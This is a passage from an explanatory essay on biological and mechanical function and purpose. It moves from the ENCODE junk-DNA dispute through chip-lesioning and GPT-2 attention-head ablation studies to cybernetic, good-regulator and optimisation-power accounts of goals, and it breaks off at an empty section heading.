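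*a*·e^(−*bd*),

where *a* is the total amount of functional DNA in a genome and *b* is the rate of turnover. Extrapolating to a distance of zero gives the amount that is functional in humans now. The result is 8.2% of the genome, with a range from 7.1% to 9.2%, and only 2.2% has stayed under constraint in both humans and mice since their lineages split. The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant over time, and Rands and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify this.

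### A dispute about a word

Graur, Zheng and colleagues had already pointed out a problem with ENCODE's figure in *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013). If 80% of the genome is functional and selection protects less than 10% of it, then at least 70% of the genome keeps its function without selection. But mutations keep arising, and a function that depends on a particular sequence should decay if nothing removes harmful mutations.

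*An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) argues that ENCODE confused what a piece of DNA does with why it exists. By ENCODE's standard, when a car hits a pedestrian, injuring pedestrians would be a function of the bonnet, and denting bonnets would be a function of the pedestrian. The heart's thump would also count as a function, since it is about as reproducible as any biochemical signature.

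ENCODE's standard for function is weaker than Robert Cummins's, although critics describe it as a causal-role definition. A stretch of DNA meets ENCODE's standard if a protein sticks to it and leaves a reproducible signature, even if the binding has no further effect and so doesn't help explain any capacity of the cell.

In *Is junk DNA bunk* (2013), Doolittle proposed a thought experiment about genomes much larger than ours, such as the lungfish genome, which is dozens of times the size of the human genome. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) notes that genome size is not closely related to how complex an organism seems. If ENCODE's tests found about as many functional elements in a lungfish as in a human, most lungfish DNA would be junk, or would at best have a structural role. If they found dozens of times as many, then either lungfish are far more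 complicated than people, or they spread the same functions over far more DNA, or the tests pick up a great deal that isn't function.

The evolutionary method can miss structural roles. DNA could be useful as a spacer, where its length would matter but its letters wouldn't, and most mutations in it would do no harm. Graur's argument doesn't cover such functions, and a search for protected sequences won't find them. Doolittle and Brunet (2017) allow for this in *On causal roles and selected effects*, where they write that perhaps 90% of human DNA contributes nothing to fitness "in any sequence-dependent way", and possibly nothing at all.

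Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, disputed that so little of the genome matters. They replied that some species have very large genomes because they carry extra copies of whole sets of chromosomes. They also called the evolutionary estimates circular. To recognise protected DNA, researchers need unprotected DNA for comparison, and they often use the remains of transposons, sequences that copied themselves around the genome long ago. If those remains have functions, the comparison is faulty.

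Rands and colleagues' results partly answer this. They measured the distance between species using old transposon remains, and again using positions in genes where changing a base doesn't alter the protein, and the two distances agreed. The old remains also had almost exactly the pattern of insertions and deletions that the researchers' model predicts for DNA without a function. This makes a large hidden error less likely, though it can't exclude functions that tolerate insertions and deletions.

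In *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (2014), Kellis, Wold and colleagues replied to the critics on behalf of ENCODE. They wrote that biology has "no universal definition of what constitutes function" and that geneticists, evolutionary biologists and biochemists rely on different evidence. They also conceded that a biochemical signature alone does not prove function. For example, the protein GATA1 binds to some sequences that red blood cells need to switch on their genes, but it also binds to many places where nobody has found any effect. Much of the RNA is also extremely scarce. In the class of RNA for which ENCODE could estimate quantities, 70% of the coverage came from sequences with less than about one copy per cell. Some of this RNA is probably noise, since a cell would need a lot of resources to run machinery that never copied the wrong stretch of DNA.

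Kellis and colleagues gave examples in which the other methods fail too. Humans make a different form of haemoglobin before birth, and a stretch of DNA between two of the haemoglobin genes helps shut this form down in adults. That stretch shows almost no constraint when compared across mammals, partly because only primates silence the genes this way. Genetic tests, in which researchers alter the DNA and look for a change in the organism, can also miss functions. Researchers have deleted long, highly conserved sequences without visible effect, perhaps because other sequences do the same job or because the effect only appears in unusual conditions.

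ENCODE's tests can miss functional DNA too. Rands and colleagues found about 70 million bases that selection seems to protect but that lie outside the genes and regulatory elements in their catalogues. They suggest that these bases may work in tissues or stages of development that ENCODE didn't examine.

The two sides mostly accepted each other's measurements. ENCODE's 2012 paper cited estimates that selection protects 3–8% of the genome and said that some of the active elements were probably neutral, meaning that selection doesn't act on them. The critics rejected the step from "active" to "functional". Someone who wants to know which DNA a cell's proteins touch can use ENCODE's map without deciding whether active DNA is functional, and Kellis and colleagues say the map matters far more than any provisional percentage.

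Later definitions are stricter. In *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020), the project requires a defined product or biochemical activities "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". This is much closer to Cummins's account because it names a capacity that the activity must contribute to. *Genomic indicators of gene function* treats junk as the null hypothesis, so researchers must demonstrate function rather than assume it, and recommends combining evolutionary and biochemical evidence.

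Evolutionary estimates of how much of the human genome is functional still range from 3% to 15%, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, and methods that allow for rapid turnover tend to give the higher values. Comparing closely related species can also reveal elements that older studies missed. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) reports regulatory elements constrained specifically in primates, and finds signs that selection still acts on them in people today. Such discoveries can raise the evolutionary estimates, but they don't support the view that every active stretch of the genome has a function.

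### The Donkey Kong transistor

Nobody knows for certain what every part of the genome does, so it is hard to say how often each method goes wrong. Engineers do know what each part of the MOS 6502 does. This microprocessor ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the chip as if it were a brain and used the standard methods of neuroscience to try to discover how it works.

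The simulation they used was built from microscope photographs of the chip and reproduces the state of 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) and the voltage on every wire. The chip's "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent for each transistor in turn. To "remove" a transistor, they forced it to stay switched on, and they counted a game as lost if the chip never drew the first frame. Nobody played the games, so the test only covered starting them up. Damage to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, damage to 200 stopped two of them, and damage to 186 stopped only one. The other 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

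Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program might use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from this result that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might draw that conclusion about its cells.

The circuit that adds digits shows how the mistake arises. A one-bit adder takes two digits, *A* and *B*, and a carry *C* from the column to its right. It outputs the remainder when *A* + *B* + *C* is divided by 2, and a new carry that is 1 if at least two of the three inputs are 1. If damage to a transistor fixes the new carry at 1, a program still works if the carry should be 1 whenever it matters, but may crash if the carry should have been 0. Which games fail therefore depends on the numbers each game adds while it starts up, even though the transistor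 has the same job in every game. If only Donkey Kong fails, that is partly because of Donkey Kong's code.

The other results are just as easy to misread. A transistor whose removal does nothing may serve an instruction that none of the three games used before its first frame. One whose removal stops every game might belong to the clock, the adder or the circuit that reads instructions. Three games that each either start or fail can produce only eight patterns of results. That gives at most 3 bits of information about each transistor, which is too little to distinguish the many jobs on the chip.

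Recording the chip's activity was misleading as well. Neuroscientists often label a cell by what it responds to. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but they knew from the chip's design that the five they showed had no direct role in producing brightness. The link probably arose because both the switching and the picture changed between stages of the game. This error resembles inferring function from biochemical activity in the genome. In both cases the measurement is real and repeatable, but the part isn't there to do what was measured.

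More sophisticated methods did a little better. One statistical technique reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, and some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could recognise the matches only because they already knew the purposes of 25 signals.

The complete wiring diagram didn't reveal the parts' functions either, although it was detailed enough to simulate the chip running the games. An engineer who knows the design also knows how the parts are organized into levels. Small groups of transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders belong to the unit that does the chip's arithmetic. At each level, a rule connects inputs to outputs. The adder's rule holds for every program anyone could write, while the removal results cover only three.

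The design also determines what counts as a malfunction. Every original 6502 has a fault in one of its jump instructions, which sometimes makes the chip read half of an address from the wrong place in memory. Someone surveying working chips would find this behaviour in all of them and might classify it as normal. It counts as a fault because the designers meant the instruction to do something else.

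The experiment doesn't prove that removing parts is useless. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as an addition. The transistors needed for that operation would have included those of the adder, and anyone who already suspected that processors contain adders could have looked for them. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains. An important difference is that a damaged brain can adapt, with one region taking over the work of another. Something similar happens in language models, even though they don't relearn anything after the damage.

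### Name movers and their backups

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Inside the model, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model updates in a series of layers. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the token at position *i*, the head computes a score *s*ᵢⱼ for each position *j* up to and including *i*. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one,

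*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ),

and then adds the weighted sum Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ to the vector at position *i*. Here **v**ⱼ is the information that the head extracts from position *j*. Engineers choose these equations, but training sets the numbers that determine the scores and the extracted information. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and nobody assigned a job to any of the 144.

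Researchers therefore infer a head's job by methods similar to those Jonas and Kording tested. They measure its activity by looking at where it directs its weights, and they remove its contribution, which is called ablation. Setting the contribution to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so many researchers instead replace it with the head's average output on other texts.

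In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". At the last word, three heads put much of their attention on "Mary" and raised the model's score for that name. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. Ablating all three reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only about 5%. Other heads, which they called "backup" name movers, had contributed little before the ablation but now did much of the copying.

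The three name mover heads do most of the copying in the intact model, yet removing them has little effect. A small effect from removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing, just as an animal's survival after a deletion is weak evidence that the deleted DNA is junk.

Calling these heads "backup" is itself a claim about function, since it suggests that they are there in case others fail. GPT-2's training might have favoured spare parts because it included dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer in a different model, and a later layer partly compensated. This also happened in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

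Some compensation is a by-product of another function. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), Callum McDougall and colleagues examined an attention head in GPT-2 small that earlier work had labelled a "negative" name mover because it pushed the model away from the correct name. They found that, across a broad range of text, the head's main role is to restrain copying. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score, which makes the model less overconfident.

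Suppose a name mover adds 3 points to the score for "Mary" and the suppressing head removes half of that, leaving a net gain of 1.5 points. If we ablate the name mover, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress, so the score falls by 1.5 points, not 3. The model appears to have repaired half the damage, although the suppressing head works the same way as before. McDougall and colleagues found that this mechanism accounts for part of the compensation in the task with names, and other mechanisms for the rest.

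The same head shows why a label can fail on new inputs. "Negative name mover" fairly describes its effect on sentences about Mary and John, where it seems to make the model worse for no reason. Its wider role appears only in other text. As with the Donkey Kong transistor, researchers had labeled the head by its effect on the task they happened to choose.

Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2024) took the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified and tested them on altered sentences, including some where the original account of how the heads cooperate predicts they will fail. The same heads still produced the right name. This supports the identification of which heads matter, but it means that the account of what they do was incomplete.

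A broader revision concerns induction heads. When the first token of an earlier pair appears again in a text, an induction head finds the pair and raises the score of the second token. Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that such heads might be behind most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, compared induction heads in 12 models with heads whose output represents the task that the examples illustrate. Ablating the task-representing heads impaired learning from a handful of examples more than ablating induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many of the task-representing heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training.

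That change makes it hard to define a head's function by its history. Training adjusts a head's numbers according to their effect on the model's errors, so its present form depends on what earlier versions did, roughly as a heart's form depends on what earlier hearts did. But if a head first spread useful information by matching pairs and now represents tasks, we have to decide how much of its training counts, which is the same problem the ostrich's wing raises.

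By "function", interpretability researchers nearly always mean something closer to Cummins's causal role. They choose a capacity, such as completing sentences with the right name, and call a head's contribution to it the head's function. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether this procedure gives a unique answer. They trained networks on simple logical tasks, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found several different sets of parts that each reproduced the whole network's behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted the same set. So even a perfect match with behaviour may not show what a part is doing. The networks were tiny and had no attention heads, so it is still unknown how often this happens in language models.

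### Activity, removal and design

Measuring a part's activity can show that it does something under stated conditions, and it helps researchers decide which parts to investigate. But it can't distinguish activity that contributes to an effect from activity that merely accompanies it, and a part that is inactive during the test may be essential at another time.

Removing a part can show that it affects a chosen outcome in a particular system and on particular inputs. This is strong evidence of a causal role if the outcome isolates one operation and the researcher checks whether other parts now contribute differently. Removing two parts together can reveal a function that removing either alone would hide. Evidence of selection can't replace these experiments, because it usually shows that a piece of DNA matters but not what it does.

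If we know how a part was designed, we know what rule it is supposed to follow and can tell a fault from normal operation. For the 6502, that knowledge came from people who had purposes for the chip, so its transistors have derived functions. No designer intended GATA1 to bind where it does. The engineers behind GPT-2 wanted it to predict text but had no intentions for any particular head. Researchers can read every number in a head, as Jonas and Kording could trace every wire on the chip, but they still have to work out which rule those numbers implement and which of the head's effects to count as its function.

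## The thermostat and the homing torpedo: purpose as feedback

Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that only processes, behaviour and whole organisms can have goals. For example, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. The best-known attempt to define a goal in physical terms came out of weapons research.

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Their short paper on purpose, written with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, grew out of this work, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The paper helped found cybernetics, a field that studied control in machines and animals together.

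In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) studied objects only by their inputs and outputs, not by what they are made of. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and divided it step by step. Each row of this table subdivides the "yes" class of the row above.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a torpedo with its own motor | Passive: a thrown stone |
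| Is the behaviour directed at a goal? | Purposeful: lifting a glass of water to drink | Purposeless: the running of a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | Teleological: a torpedo that seeks its target | Non-teleological: a snake's strike at a frog |
| Does the object extrapolate? | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

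"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock has no goal in this sense because its hands don't move towards any final condition, even though its maker had a purpose for it. A gun has no goal either, because someone can just as easily fire it at random.

The third row depends on negative feedback, in which the error, the gap between the object's present state and its goal, produces a response that reduces the error. Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to a signal without correcting it. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need such feedback, but the snake's strike doesn't fit that claim. Nahas thinks they used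 "feedback" in two ways. A signal from the frog starts the strike, but the strike is too fast for any further signal to guide it.

Wiener and Bigelow soon applied the theory to medicine. They knew that a feedback machine that overcorrects swings from side to side, further each time, and they asked Rosenblueth whether any illness had this effect on people. He immediately named purpose tremor, which often follows damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. A patient's hand is steady at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The three men suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

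The tremor is evidence that feedback guides human movement, but it doesn't show whether feedback is what makes the movement purposeful. According to Okasha, Ernst Mayr held that feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise, and that what is essential is an evolved programme, mainly in the genes, that starts and guides the process. Ernest Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is also programmed, yet nobody considers it goal-directed.

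### The cause comes first

Suppose a torpedo turns left at noon and hits a ship three minutes later. It turned because the microphone on its left side was picking up more engine noise than the one on its right, and the difference moved the rudder. If we say that it turned left in order to hit the ship, we seem to explain the turn by something that hadn't happened yet. Feedback explains the turn by the difference in noise at noon, which would have caused it even if the ship had later escaped.

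Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had a bad reputation mainly because people had defined it to require causes that come after their effects. They even called purposefulness "quite independent of causality". Nahas finds this odd, and thinks they most likely meant that purpose belongs to the description of a system's outward behaviour and causation to that of its inner workings.

A thermostat shows how little the future has to do with it. Let *T* be the temperature of a room, *T*_out the temperature outside and *T*_set the temperature on the dial. Suppose that the system heats the room in proportion to the error, and cools it in the same way if it gets too warm. Then

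d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − *T*_out) + *K*(*T*_set − *T*).

The first term is the heat that leaks through the walls, and *k* is larger for leakier walls. The second is the response to the error, and *K* measures its strength. Every quantity on the right side of the equation is a present value. Even *T*_set, which the owner thinks of as the temperature the room will reach, is physically the present position of a dial.

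The temperature stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens at

*T*_rest = (*kT*_out + *KT*_set) / (*k* + *K*).

If it gets 10 degrees colder outside, the resting temperature therefore falls by 10*k*/(*k* + *K*), which is 1 degree when *K* = 9*k*. With the dial at 20, the room settles at 19 degrees when it is 10 degrees outside, and at 18 when it is 0 degrees outside. If the heater instead always gives the same output *h*, the equation becomes d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − *T*_out) + *h*. The room then rests at *T*_out + *h*/*k*, so its temperature falls by the full 10 degrees. A constant heater that keeps the room at 19 degrees when it is 10 degrees outside keeps it at only 9 when it is 0 degrees outside.

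On a cold day the room stays a little below 20 degrees, because at 20 the error would be zero, the heater would give no heat and the room would cool. A larger *K* narrows the gap, but real sensors and heaters respond with a delay, so if *K* is too large the temperature starts to swing like the hand of a patient with purpose tremor.

### The unheated room

If we switch the heating off, *K* is zero and the equation becomes d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − *T*_out). If someone then briefly opens a hot oven in the room, the temperature rises and returns to the outside temperature, which mathematicians call an attractor. The leak through the walls has the same form as the heater's response, since in both a temperature difference causes a change that reduces it, but nobody thinks an unheated room has the goal of matching the outside temperature.

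We can rewrite the thermostat equation as d*T*/d*t* = −(*k* + *K*)(*T* − *T*_rest), so in steady weather a heated room behaves exactly like an unheated room with leakier walls on a warmer day. These two rooms would respond differently to a change in the weather. But suppose we replace the heating with a thin wall to a neighbour's flat that always stays at *T*_set. If heat crosses the wall at the rate *K*(*T*_set − *T*), the room obeys the thermostat equation in all weathers. No definition based only on the equation for the room's temperature can therefore attribute purpose to the thermostat but not to the thin wall.

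Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that the room with the thin wall is passive, because all its heat comes from next door, while a heating system burns its own fuel. But two of them gave up this answer in a dispute with the philosopher Richard Taylor.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the 1943 paper's definitions were far too broad. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, an object that stays still while other things move around it is behaving. The definition of a goal relies on the word "correlation", which the paper never explains, and in ordinary usage even the hands of a clock are correlated. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without implicitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship and sinks reaches a definite relation to the ship, and then another to the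 seabed. We call the ship its goal, rather than the seabed, because we know that navies use torpedoes to attack ships.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. Nahas notes that they also changed their classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, giving a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. A compass needle swings back to north without fuel, much as an unheated room cools to the temperature of the street, so they could no longer exclude the room for being passive. Taylor agreed that the reply clarified their position, but he still thought they needed human purposes to say what a machine's goal is.

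*The Teleological Mechanism*, a forum post that applies the 1943 classes to AI and other systems, instead suggests that behaviour is purposeful if it reduces entropy, roughly the disorder of matter and energy, "within the system and its outputs". The rooms are a problem for this criterion too. A warm room loses entropy as it cools to the temperature of the street, while a cold room gains entropy when a thermostat warms it, so only the cooling room would count as purposeful. If we also count the entropy of everything the escaping heat warms, the total rises in both cases and neither is purposeful.

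### Marbles, pendulums and governors

Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff, who published his account in 1950, looked for the difference in how a system is organised. For Nagel, goal-directed behaviour is plastic, meaning the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistent, meaning it adjusts when something pushes it off course. His standard example is the water in human blood. If you drink a lot or sweat heavily, your kidneys change how fast they remove water and your muscles change how fast they release it, so the blood stays at about 90% water.

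A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, because it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back if you push it. A pendulum in a gusty wind does much the same. Nagel conceded that almost every process meets these two conditions, so he took a third from Sommerhoff, that the variables governing the system must be independent. At a given moment, the value of one must be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others.

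Gravity and the slope determine the force that pushes a marble two centimetres up the side of a bowl towards the bottom. In a room at 17 degrees, by contrast, the heater could have any output, and only the wiring makes that output depend on the temperature. The condition seems to express the idea that a regulator adds a connection that the laws of nature don't supply.

This is hard to state precisely. Bedau tries several versions in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. If we only require that two independent variables govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length changes with the air temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes that pendulum but admits one with a steel bob above a magnet. Also requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes Nagel's own example, because kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each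 other. We also can't require the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbances, because a good regulator matches its restoring forces to the disturbances.

Nagel's final version allows for this. It requires the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Bedau replies that the marble passes this test too, because if you smash the bowl, nothing balances the pushes on the marble any more.

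A defender of Nagel could answer that unhitching a governor leaves the engine and the arms intact and removes only the link between them, whereas smashing the bowl destroys the part that restores the marble to the centre. Connecting the governor the wrong way round, so that a fast engine gets more steam, doesn't separate the two cases, because turning the bowl upside down likewise makes the marble roll away from the centre. The governor still differs physically from the marble, because its arms carry far less energy than the steam they control. The marble, the compass needle and the thin wall have no such weak signal controlling a strong flow, so this test would exclude all three, but it wouldn't tell us what a regulator's goal is.

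That becomes clear when a regulator is faulty. Bedau points out that a broken goal-directed system pursues the wrong state with plasticity and persistence, and so appears to have the wrong goal. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads 5 degrees too low. The heater then responds to *T*_set − (*T* − 5), which equals (*T*_set + 5) − *T*. With the dial at 20, it responds exactly as a perfect thermostat would with its dial at 25. To call this a fault, we have to look at the dial and at what the person who turned it wanted.

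We could accept this and say that a system has a goal only relative to somebody's interest in it. Bedau objects that there would then have been no goals before there were people, that undiscovered species have goals in which nobody takes an interest, and that caring where a marble ends up doesn't give the marble a goal. He attributes these problems to defining goals without mentioning value. Anyone who wants a physical definition must then explain what makes an outcome good for a system. On organisational accounts, the good outcome is staying alive, which fits the regulation of water in our blood but not the thermostat. Nahas concludes that feedback machines are a poor model for organisms, because a machine's purpose is derived.

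Daniel McShea and colleagues are more willing to count non-living systems as goal-directed. On their account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a goal-directed system moves within a larger field that directs it without fully determining what it does. In an embryo, a gradient of gene expression directs the cells. Critics find this account too permissive. For the torpedo, the field would be the noise around the ship, and it is unclear what would direct the torpedo if there were no ship.

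### The ship that isn't there

Suppose a submarine fires a homing torpedo into an empty bay, where the torpedo circles until its fuel runs out. It is the same device as before and is working properly. But the 1943 definition treats a goal as a relation to another object, and here there is no other object and no signal from one, so strictly the torpedo's search has no goal. The same problem arises when a person searches the house for keys that are at the office.

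We could instead say that the torpedo would hit a ship if a ship were there. But it would also hit a decoy that makes the right noise, so we have to decide which imaginary situations define its goal. We could also define the goal as a state inside the torpedo, where the error signal is zero. This state can exist in an empty bay, but a torpedo whose sensor has jammed at zero would then have achieved its goal.

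Animals also follow signals that do not always lead to what benefits them. Larry Wright discussed plankton that swim up and down over the course of a day. Researchers can use artificial lights to show that this behaviour keeps the light around the plankton roughly constant, which Wright called its goal. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks the advantage is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. Experiments on feedback can identify the variable the plankton regulate, but not why regulating it was useful.

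A third approach uses what the agent expects. In 1917, Perry had suggested in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* that an action is purposeful when it happens because it agrees with what the agent expects. An expectation exists in the present, and an agent can expect a ship that isn't there. Taylor's own account used belief and desire in a similar way, including beliefs that the agent has never consciously thought about. Nagel objected that such accounts don't cover tadpoles, which turn into frogs without wanting or believing anything. The accounts also don't explain, in physical terms, what makes a state of a torpedo an expectation of a ship.

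### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seemed to provide such an explanation in their 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If this were true, anything that regulates well would represent what it regulates.

They proved something narrower. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem for regulators that minimize the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is the average number of bits that an outcome carries, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. The simplest of these regulators must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, which roughly means that each state of the system corresponds to one state of the regulator.

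Suppose a room stays at 20 degrees if the heating is off in mild weather, low in cold weather and high in freezing weather. The simplest perfect regulator follows this rule, so its setting depends only on the weather, and in this sense it is a model of the weather. Now suppose a switch chooses at random between two identical heaters. The room is just as steady, but the weather no longer determines which heater is on, so this regulator is not a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. Their theorem excludes it only because it is needlessly complicated.

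The theorem also assumes that the regulator has complete information about the system's state. Low entropy only means the outcome hardly varies, so a regulator that always keeps a bedroom at 50 degrees does as well by this measure as one that keeps it at 20.

The thermostat is an imperfect regulator and never senses the weather, but its heater's output still depends on the outside temperature. Once the room has settled, that output is *kK*(*T*_set − *T*_out)/(*k* + *K*), so anyone who knows the constants can work out the outside temperature from the gas meter. The heat that comes through the thin wall follows the same formula, so being a model of the weather in this weak sense doesn't distinguish the purposeful room from the one with the thin wall.

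Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different theorem, which covers agents that sense only part of their surroundings. It uses another notion of a model, in which an observer can interpret the agent's states as beliefs. Let *x* be the state of the agent and *y* the state of its environment. The observer first chooses a "good set" *G* of pairs (*x*, *y*), which describes what should happen. The agent is a good regulator if *G* contains a non-empty set *R* that the pair never leaves once it is inside. The observer then treats an agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states

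*B*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}.

The theorem is that *R* meets the conditions for good regulation exactly when these beliefs update consistently, always imply that the goal is being met, and are possible in at least one state of the agent.

Suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. It switches the heater off at 24 degrees and on at 20, and the room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. If the heater is on and the room is at 20, 21, 22 or 23 degrees, or the heater is off and the room is at 21, 22, 23 or 24, then one of these eight combinations will also hold a minute later. These eight pairs form *R*. We can therefore interpret "heater on" as the belief that the room is at 20 to 23 degrees, and "heater off" as the belief that it is at 21 to 24. After another minute of heating, someone with the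 first belief would conclude that the room was at 21 to 24. If the sensor doesn't report 24, that leaves 21 to 23, which is compatible with the belief for "heater on". If the sensor reports 24, the heater switches off, and 24 is compatible with the belief for "heater off". The thermostat's "beliefs" change as a reasonable person's would, except that some information gets lost.

This theorem helps with the missing ship because Virgo and colleagues allow the environment in the model to differ from the agent's actual environment. If a torpedo would stay on course for a ship in some imaginary sea, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that sea, even while it circles an empty bay. But the observer has to choose the imaginary sea, and could choose one that contains a decoy.

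The theorem is less help with the unheated room, because it applies to too many things. Virgo and colleagues point out that it covers even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, as a detective's would with each clue, and they call such a model trivial. By the same reasoning, the wall of an unheated room is a good regulator in a climate that always keeps the room between 19 and 25 degrees. The wall may differ from the thermostat in that its model is trivial, but they leave open how to measure how trivial a model is.

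They also write that the observer imposes the good set, and they don't claim to have found goals in physics. The good set could be part of a designer's specification, for example, or a biologist's stand-in for a hypothesis about evolution. The observer also has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. They mention ways that might remove the observer, such as studying every possible choice at once or scoring the choices numerically. Another is to define the good set as all the states in which the system still exists. That might suit an animal, but a thermostat stays intact in a cold room, so its good set would include temperatures far below 19 degrees.

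## The bottle cap, the liver and the ball in a valley: purpose as optimisation

Someone must choose a set of good temperatures before we can say whether a thermostat regulates well. An older proposal starts from a similar choice, a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. It then measures how unlikely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would be by chance. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) expressed this improbability in bits.

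Suppose there are *N* equally likely outcomes, and *m* of them are at least as good as the one that happened. The optimisation power is then

−log₂(*m*/*N*) bits.

The best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits. The second best of eight, an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), scores 2 bits, because 2/8 is 1/4. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the total probability of outcomes at least as good as the actual one replaces *m*/*N*. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes these probabilities from a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

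Suppose that an unheated room is equally likely to be at any whole number of degrees from 1 to 32, and that its owner wants it as close to 20 as possible. If a thermostat brings the room to 20, the outcome scores 5 bits. If it only reaches 19, three temperatures are at least as good (19, 20 and 21), and the score is 3.4 bits. In a mild climate where the unheated room would be at 20 half the time, reaching 20 scores only 1 bit. If the owner of the original room wanted it as cold as possible, 20 of the 32 temperatures would be at least as good as 20 degrees, so reaching 20 would score 0.7 bits. The thermostat does the same thing in all three cases where the room reaches 20, but the scores differ because they also depend on a ranking of temperatures and a baseline for the unheated room, neither of which is a fact about the thermostat.

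The ranking is especially easy to abuse. If 30 coin flips give a jumbled sequence, we can say that somebody wanted exactly that sequence, and the outcome then scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky replies that we should say something has a preference only if doing so shortens our whole description of what happens.

Yudkowsky's measure avoids a problem with defining purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces entropy, a definition that fails for a thermostat warming a room. He imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to "saved" removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit of entropy to go somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares where the photon goes, so the outcome ranks higher even though the total entropy hasn't fallen. He points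 out that the second law would make optimisation impossible if our preferences didn't separate the variables we care about from everything else.

He also treats a high score as evidence that an optimiser was at work. A commenter on his post objected that this depends on what optimisers usually achieve. If we know that any optimiser in the area would reach at least 100 bits, an outcome that scores 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone produces one that good only once in 1,024 tries.

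### A cap, a liver and a Go player

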